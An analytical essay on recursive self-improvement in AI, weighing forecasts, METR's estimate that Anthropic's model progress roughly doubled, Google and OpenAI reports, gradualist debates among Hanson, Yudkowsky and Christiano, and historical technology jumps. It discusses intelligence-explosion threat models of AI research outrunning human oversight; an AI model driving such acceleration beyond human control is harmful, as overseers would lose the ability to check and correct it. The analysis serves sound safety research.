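Forecasts for broad ability are much later. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, with forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert predicted 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, predicted 2047.

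Clark's forecast and the panel's aren't directly comparable, so they don't imply that AI will spend twenty years improving itself before it becomes general. Clark's forecast covers one field, while the panel's covers every desk job, at a standard that most professionals in those jobs don't meet. Clark also gave the probability of an event by a certain date, while the panel's medians exclude the possibility that the milestone comes after 2100 or never arrives.

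The respondents also differ. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he can see internal results that outsiders can't, but he also has a commercial interest in people expecting rapid progress. The panel came from outside the company. If Clark would also give an early date for the broad milestone, and the panel a late one for an AI that builds its successor, they would agree about the order of the two events and disagree only about how soon they will happen. Both forecasts date from the spring of 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

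Neither question was about acceleration itself. An earlier METR survey, from August 2025, came closer by covering the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8 per cent chance. These aren't forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration, because companies could also speed up the growth by buying more chips. Somebody would have to ask the same forecasters about both thresholds to learn which one they expect first.

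## What has been measured inside AI companies

Records from inside AI companies are better evidence than forecasts of how strong the feedback loop is. They measure three things that people often confuse: how much of the research work AI does, how much faster research goes, and whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and hardly change its pace. AI could also double the pace of research without causing any further speed-up.

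### How much of the work AI does

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day of human work. Until June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and each of the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth.

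The share of tasks that agents finish is a better measure than their running time, because an hour of running may produce nothing useful. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on harder tasks. Over the latest six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

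These rates depend on which tasks researchers hand over. The figures understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which jobs suit an agent. OpenAI also uses an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded, and leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

People still make most of the high-level decisions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction, although every category had grown since January. Anthropic similarly wrote in April that AI's acceleration of its work was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

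METR found the same pattern when it tested public models from outside the companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse at some tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

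A time horizon that doubles every four months is rising very quickly, but if the doubling time stays the same, so does the growth rate. Time horizons also measure what AI can do by itself on a test, while how much AI speeds up a laboratory depends on everything else the laboratory has to do.

### From lines of code to research speed

In their June 2026 article, Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model of production to estimate how much this sped up research, since eight times as much code does not imply research that is eight times as fast.

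In the simplest version, a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as reading, thinking and planning experiments:

output = code^½ × other work^½.

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This version fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which nobody knows. But the answer turns out to depend very little on it. The table shows three cases that would each produce eight times as much code, if researchers spent half their time coding before AI and now divide their time in the most productive way:

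| How well code replaces other work | Speed of coding, per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly | 23 times as fast | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (the simplest version) | 8 times as fast | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Well | 4.8 times as fast | 83% | 2.9 times |

Only an enormous gain in coding speed could explain so much code if code is a poor substitute for other work, because researchers who can code faster then move their time to that other work. A smaller gain is enough if code is a good substitute, since researchers then spend most of the day coding.

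The weak point is the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is as valuable as a line in 2023. In early 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly decided whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. They wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code with AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by the trial's middle estimate of 1.8 times, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the researcher's output only about doubles. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of the code might have very little value, which would reduce the gain in output to about 1.6 times.

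Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with him. In his favour, code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and it's hard to see why its code would have become three times as wordy in six months.

When researchers work faster, research speeds up by less, because they still have to share the same chips. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research rises with the speed of researchers to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays fixed. On that rule, research goes about 1.7 times as fast when researchers work 2.5 times as fast, and 1.3 times as fast when they work 1.6 times as fast. To double the pace of research, they would have to work about 3.5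 times as fast. So Anthropic's eightfold increase in code probably reflects a real speed-up in research, but one of less than two times, at least in the spring of 2026 and counting only AI's help with coding.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the pace of AI R&D is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmark data included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's AI for the work.

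METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
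| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be a surprise |

If the main estimate is right, the last year brought nearly two years of progress at the old rate. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty in the benchmark, and METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

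METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later improvement, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the following year's progress look faster.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Anthropic also gave a private version to METR's evaluators, who wrote the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators, according to Brinsa. Both estimates come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement isn't independent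 confirmation. Still, the speed-up was larger than some specialists had predicted. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. AI may have contributed by making experiments quicker to set up. Another researcher said people used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more ideas.

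METR gave much less weight to what staff said about their own speed. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR called this very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's trial in early 2025 supports this caution, because the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Part of that error came from inexperience with AI, which isn't a problem for Anthropic's staff.

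The twelvefold figure is not absurd, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to the help that researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms alone must supply the extra progress. They would have to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast.
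2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, to between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months at the new pace researchers need still more help, perhaps 10 times in all.

The calculation shows that a twelvefold gain for researchers is compatible with a doubled pace of progress. It can't confirm either number, because it starts from METR's estimate. The twelvefold figure is also much higher than Kwa's 2.5 times. Some of the gap arises because Kwa's data end in June, and Anthropic's staff had better models by October. Kwa also left out any help that AI gives with reading, planning and analysis.

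Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

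Anyone can compare the estimate of 1.9 with the scores of released models, at least roughly. But outsiders can't check the 80 per cent at all, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it and its own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also didn't try the unreleased models itself. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. METR's judgement may still be right, and METR is a more credible source than the company because it took no money and saw the internal data. But it is the only outside source on what caused the speed-up.

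### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026, Google reported no comparable change. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in a heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google also found that AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

In an interview the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described a much larger role for self-improvement. He said it was a major factor in both the better quality of recent models and their faster release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*), but he didn't claim that the loop was running by itself.

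The two statements don't have to conflict. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and its report covers only the first. Kavukcuoglu was also using "recursive self-improvement" in its wide sense, in which AI helps people with tasks such as generating training data and finding bugs. AI can help a great deal in this way without progress accelerating. Improvements get harder to find, so a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. In that case, progress would look steady even though it would have slowed without AI.

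A busy release schedule is also poor evidence of faster research, because a company can release several sizes and versions of a model from one body of work. Google's own finding of no significant acceleration is better evidence, but it came too early to show whether the pace has changed since October.

### What else could double the pace

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the cause might not be a feedback loop. Part of the increase could come from what the tests cover, because AI companies train their models heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and benchmarks contain many such tasks. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, a setup that recent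 training had not focused on. That test had few older results, though, so Epoch AI might have missed a real acceleration.

The index's scale is also a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized steps like a thermometer's. If a point is easier to gain near the top of the index than near the bottom, a model's score can rise faster without the model improving faster. In METR's alternative analyses, different assumptions about task difficulty moved its estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

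A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line, equivalent to about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, scored only one point above it. One explanation is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model, and a company can't increase model size that much every year.

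This explanation has since become weaker, because the newer internal models in METR's data don't fit a single step at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could fit that pattern. Including the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR also thought they made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

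More staff and more chips could also raise the pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also needs computing power for experiments. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown a lot. Acceleration that comes from buying more chips isn't self-sustaining, because it stops when the purchases stop growing.

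### Feedback below and above the threshold

Suppose all of the speed-up does come from AI. If AI had doubled the speed of research in a single step and then stopped getting more helpful, the pace would fall back as the easy ideas ran out, and it would fall faster the more quickly research got harder. For example, algorithms might have been tripling in efficiency each year, with each doubling of efficiency halving the percentage gain from the same effort. If staff and chips kept growing as before, the pace would then be 1.4 times the old one after six months, 1.2 times after a year and 1.06 times after two years.

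A pace that stays at double for a year or more would therefore suggest that AI's help keeps growing. This is the most worrying part of Cotra's argument, and it gives good reason to think that some feedback is already at work. But feedback can double the pace and still be below the critical threshold. With a reproduction number of 0.5, each improvement people make leads to a total of two, counting the original, so the pace settles at twice what it would have been and stays there as long as people and chips keep driving it.

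Cotra's own figures fit this case. She thinks that if overall progress doubled in pace, algorithms could be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If that pace became permanent and AI caused all of the speedup, the reproduction number would be between 0.6 and 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated 0.6, using different data. In their estimate, each index point made research 9 per cent more productive, while self-sustaining acceleration required 15 per cent.

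The doubled pace could also be part of a much larger acceleration. If the reproduction number has recently passed 1, progress might be twice as fast this year, four times as fast next year and faster again after that. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single measurement of speed, however exact, can't show whether it will compound. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration. If METR is right, compounding is more likely, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

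### Data that would tell them apart

The possible explanations make different predictions about what would happen next or under other conditions:

| Explanation for the doubled pace | What the data would show |
| --- | --- |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Much smaller gains on new kinds of task that the developer had no chance to train for |
| One-off gain | A pace that drifts back towards the old one over the next year or two |
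| More staff or computing power | No speed-up left after adjusting for the growth in both |
| Feedback below the threshold | A pace that settles at a higher level while staff and chips grow as before, and falls if they stop growing |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | A pace that keeps rising even after adjusting for staff and chips |

METR's assessment covers only one year after the change, which is too short to show whether the pace is settling or still rising. Several more generations of models would help, provided that evaluators know when the company began using each one internally. METR had these dates for Anthropic. Someone who counts only public releases will get the generation time wrong, because an unreleased model may still help to build the next one.

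Companies could also run experiments. For a few weeks, a laboratory could randomly assign its research teams to the newest model, last year's model or no AI at all, with equal computing budgets, and compare how much each group improved a training method. This would replace staff's guesses about their own speed with a measurement. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether AI's help is growing faster than the problems are getting harder, which determines whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. A company in a race would be giving up a lot, however, by denying some of its researchers their best tool. A few weeks might also be too short to measure research judgement, because a good choice of direction can take months to produce results.

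Some of the necessary figures already exist. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress, along with data on staff and computing power, but Anthropic redacted the estimates. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its September report includes agent-hours, success rates and spending on AI, but no estimate of how much faster its models are improving.

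## Whether the self-improvement threshold is also gradual

Better records from AI companies would show how quickly the feedback loop is getting stronger, but people could still disagree about whether self-sustaining acceleration has a distinct start. Gradualists argue that self-improvement has been building up for a very long time and that AI will continue to take over research little by little. If they are right, the start of self-sustaining acceleration will be as hard to pinpoint as the arrival of AGI.

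### Technology has always improved technology

Hanson made an early version of this objection in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the improvements form a loop, where tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. Hanson calls a burst of such mutual improvement a "storm" and says that storms usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in all of history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

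Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this very promising start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argues that this happened because useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

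Hanson had already applied this reasoning to AI in *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list message. He argued that a single AI would be just one part of "our larger system of self-improvement" and could outpace the rest only if it had an enormous advantage in sharing knowledge within itself.

Yudkowsky gave his usual reply, that none of these loops improved the human brain. He compared a bond owner who spends the $10 of interest paid each year, and so receives the same amount every year, with one who uses it to buy more bonds and gets compound growth. Engelbart's tools could help someone cut and paste, but not think of a better argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20 per cent would be 2 per cent.

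The supply of human minds also grows slowly. The world's population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year, and a new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train. A company with spare chips can start another copy of a trained AI in minutes. So Hanson is right that self-improvement in the wide sense is as old as toolmaking, but AI systems that do research add a link that the earlier loops lacked, and they add it gradually as they take on a larger share of the research.

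Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall almost at once or to explode, because it would take exactly the right law of diminishing returns to produce anything in between. He called the gap between the two outcomes an "extremely narrow" keyhole. The growth equations make it look wider than that. Suppose an AI starts at 1 and at first improves at a rate of 100 per cent a year, with exponents just below, at and just above the boundary:

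| Exponent | Level after 1 year | Level after 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 |

An observer could hardly tell these AIs apart after one year. After five years, none has stalled, and none has exploded within days. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic also seems to fall between those extremes, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose prediction was about an AI that improves itself without human help.

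Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the process of invention matter most, writing and science should have caused the great speed-ups in growth. But few people could write when farming began, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky answered that population and output are the wrong things to measure. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20 per cent better but use 10 per cent more energy, and the result could be fewer wolves. The example is fair, but his answer left the theory without a measurement that could count against it.

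### Research taken over task by task

Christiano defended gradualism in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which according to Astral Codex Ten revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI, and that he expects weaker AI to have transformed the world by then. By the same reasoning, an AI that can do half of a researcher's work should come before one that can do all of it, so the research speed-up from AI should pass through all the values in between.

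Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one, and gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. According to AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

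A simple model in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how little warning the economy might give. In the model, AI can do anything people can, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the last few years before output doubles within a year look like this:

| Years before the first one-year doubling begins | AI output compared with human output | Growth in total output over the next year |
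| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

AI output grows by the same factor every year, yet the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year. If human output stays flat, total output rises by 98 per cent over the four years before that doubling begins. This falls just short of the four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires for a slow takeoff, so the takeoff counts as fast. If human output instead grows by 3 per cent a year, the four-year rise is about 119 per cent and the takeoff counts as slow, though people living through the two versions would notice almost no difference.

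Something similar can happen inside a laboratory. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original research work every year and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research is twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, human speed stops limiting it. Most of the speed-up comes at the end, even though automation proceeds at a constant rate. In practice, a shortage of chips and the time AI needs to do its share would limit the speed-up. But the example shows that even if Christiano is right that the speed-up passes through every intermediate value, people could have very little time between a modest speed-up and an enormous one.

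His test also uses the wrong measure for dating the start of self-sustaining acceleration, because world output depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, how many robots they can buy and what regulators allow. A laboratory could automate its research well before the effects showed up in the world economy. Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled while world output was growing far too slowly to double in four years.

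### Whether RSI is better defined than AGI

Critics also object that RSI is as vague a term as AGI. In May 2026, a month before the newsletter article with the same title, TechCrunch published an article called *RSI Is the New AGI*, which said that RSI was "just as hard to pin down". The people it quotes describe RSI in different ways. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that progress was "a continuum" but that RSI as people describe it would be "a next level of acceleration". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said that the classic definition requires that there be "no humans needed". Doris Xin, the founder of a start-up whose AI agent had won 28 medals in a machine-learning competition, argued that with unlimited computing power and time, "we are already there". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made the same comparison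 between RSI and AGI when OpenAI published its research on the subject, calling RSI the company's "new AGI".

The TechCrunch article also describes Cotra's attempt to replace the single term "RSI" with three milestones. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could still do some research without any humans, "parity" when AI alone is as good at research as humans alone, and "supremacy" when AI alone does better than AI and humans together. She wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, and she expected supremacy within a year of parity. These definitions are clearer, but none of them includes acceleration, which even full automation doesn't guarantee.

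Salvaggio also questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions taken from unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents could build the machinery for experiments, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and start again. If the "self" is only the model, the loop is incomplete because a person has to redirect the research. Counting that person as part of the "self" completes the loop, but makes it hard to distinguish from an ordinary research group with very good tools.

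Defining the threshold by the strength of the loop avoids part of this problem. In a research note, METR (2026), two of the economists who worked on the calibration with Cunningham's team explain that they care about RSI because they want to forecast AI's capabilities, so they need to know whether to expect an acceleration. The answer depends on whether the loop's strength is above 1, not on what counts as RSI.

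A gradualist can answer that the number depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Yudkowsky made this point about Engelbart in 2008. If a group produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, making the group 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5 per cent. For the whole computer industry, most of that outside progress would count as internal, and the loop would be much stronger. For the same reason, every AI laboratory could be below 1 while the industry as a whole was above it.

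The number also depends on how one measures progress, so it is no more a plain fact about the world than a score on an AGI test. But a definition of AGI needs a pass mark, and nothing special happens at any particular one. An AI that beats 51 per cent of skilled adults is much like one that beats 49 per cent. Defining the critical threshold still requires choosing a measure and a boundary, but not a pass mark, because the loop behaves differently above and below 1.

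The self-improvement threshold is similar to the boiling point of water, which depends on pressure and is 100 °C at sea level but about 90 °C at an altitude of 3,000 metres. Water still has a definite boiling point at any given pressure. But everyone agrees on how to measure pressure, and there is no agreed measure of AI capability, so two careful groups could study the same laboratory today and put it on opposite sides of the threshold. The self-improvement threshold is better defined than AGI in principle, but in 2026 it is hardly any easier to recognise.

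### How often technologies jump

Another argument for gradualism comes from the history of other technologies. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in their progress to help judge whether AI progress was likely to jump too. It collected about ninety suggested cases, found data on 38 trends, such as building height and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and compared each new record with the earlier trend.

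AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation with an example. Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new invention reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken a hundred years, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years ahead, and "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

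*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that only ten events produced large, robust jumps. For a given trend, the chance of one was about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a decade. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers sought out trends that might contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls the results a loose upper bound. About a third of its trends had at least one large, robust jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a separate estimate of about 4 technologies in 50, and even that might be too high.

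The investigation included two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where AlexNet, the 2012 program famous for starting the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend.

The annual rate of jumps understates their importance, however, because many of the 38 trends include centuries in which little happened. Large, robust jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all the progress in those trends. In a field that moves as quickly as AI, this share may be a more useful guide than the annual rate.

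Some of the jumps also came from smooth progress. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually, but the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. In 1919 an aeroplane had enough range to fly the Atlantic without stopping, and it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI research could produce the same pattern. If a project has ten necessary steps and AI gets steadily better at all of them, the number of projects it completes alone may stay near zero until it can manage the hardest step.

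Grace's finding about growth rates is more relevant to self-improvement. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, and around the time of the first jet-propelled cars it began to rise by 164 miles an hour each year. Yet no single car was even ten years ahead of the trend over the record's whole history. In 14 of the 15 trends, a sharp change of rate coincided with some jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The rarity of large jumps is therefore good evidence against an AI that becomes vastly more capable overnight, but much weaker evidence against a change in how fast AI improves.

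AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that an intelligence explosion wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but it could look very much like one if the growth rate rose quickly enough. AI Impacts still doubts that this will happen, because feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast or far enough to dominate everything else. Hanson made the same point about storms. It is a reason to start out sceptical, but evidence about this particular loop, such as estimates of its strength, should count for more than the record of feedback loops in general.

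### What AI researchers expect

People who work on AI also disagree about this. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 main questions, including how AI would speed up AI research, whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, what would indicate that one was starting, and what governments and companies should do about it.

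Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a gradual path, in which AI first helps with programming and then works more and more independently until it can do research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data came up in five.

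Researchers' opinions differed partly by employer. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through step-by-step improvement, while academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false, and academics described a culture of scepticism after decades of broken promises in AI. Some participants also pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

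Two researchers at leading companies disagreed, however, about whether there is a threshold. One criticised the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement isn't happening today but somebody will one day get it working, and expected something "much more gradual". The other said there was a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can evaluate its own answers well enough that human time stops limiting progress. Both could be right, because a model's judgement could improve gradually until it was good enough for people to stop checking its work. The pace of research would then depend on something else, such as the supply of chips.

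The study is a better guide to the arguments than to how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. To compare groups, the researchers had Claude classify each person's position from the transcripts. The interviews also predate the models of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

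### Four senses of "discrete"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several properties. Someone who calls the self-improvement threshold discrete may mean any of these:

- a jump in ability, in which AI becomes much more capable in a single step
- a change of regime, in which the same causes begin to have a different kind of effect
- a short interval, in which the whole change takes days or weeks
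- a datable moment, which people could mark on a calendar

Heating water shows that a change of regime need not involve a jump or happen especially quickly. A two-kilowatt kettle warms a litre of water by about half a degree every second. When the water reaches 100 °C at sea level, it enters a new regime in which its temperature stops rising and the same heat turns it into steam. The temperature didn't jump, since the water was at 99 °C two seconds earlier. The change to steam is also slow, because the kettle would need about 19 minutes to boil dry, compared with less than three to bring cold water to the boil. Someone with a thermometer can time the start of boiling quite precisely, but someone watching the bubbles can't, because the first ones form on the hot base while the rest of the water is still cooler.

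The evidence is mostly against a jump in AI ability. Large jumps are rare in other technologies, and AI Impacts found none in chess or image recognition. Scores on single tests do jump, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 between July and September 2026. But a score, like the Atlantic record, can jump when several gradually improving skills become good enough together.

A change of regime has much better support. It follows from the arithmetic of the loop, and sharp changes in growth rate have happened in many technologies. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, which rises smoothly in the August 2026 model as the reproduction number passes 1. The comparison with boiling water fails in one respect, because people may not notice when the loop passes its threshold.

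Yudkowsky and Christiano both think an intelligence explosion is likely, but they disagree, mainly about how fast it would be and what would come before it. Current research supports Christiano's more gradual view, because training a leading model and testing the ideas behind it take months, so the first few rounds of self-improvement could hardly fit into a week. Nobody has measured how much shorter later rounds could get.

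A datable moment is the least likely of the four. Different measures and boundaries could give dates that are years apart, and any estimate of the loop's strength near 1 will be too rough to identify the right one. The public may also lack the necessary data. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Historians have the same problem with the Industrial Revolution. It permanently raised the growth rate of the world economy, but nobody can name the year it began.

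## How contracts and safety policies use the two thresholds

A contract or a safety policy has to specify when its terms begin to apply. OpenAI and Microsoft once made payments and licences depend on the arrival of AGI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a safety threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and plan extra precautions for when they reach it.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

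When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) traces this idea in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. TechRadar describes the original version as rather vague and says that only OpenAI could invoke it.

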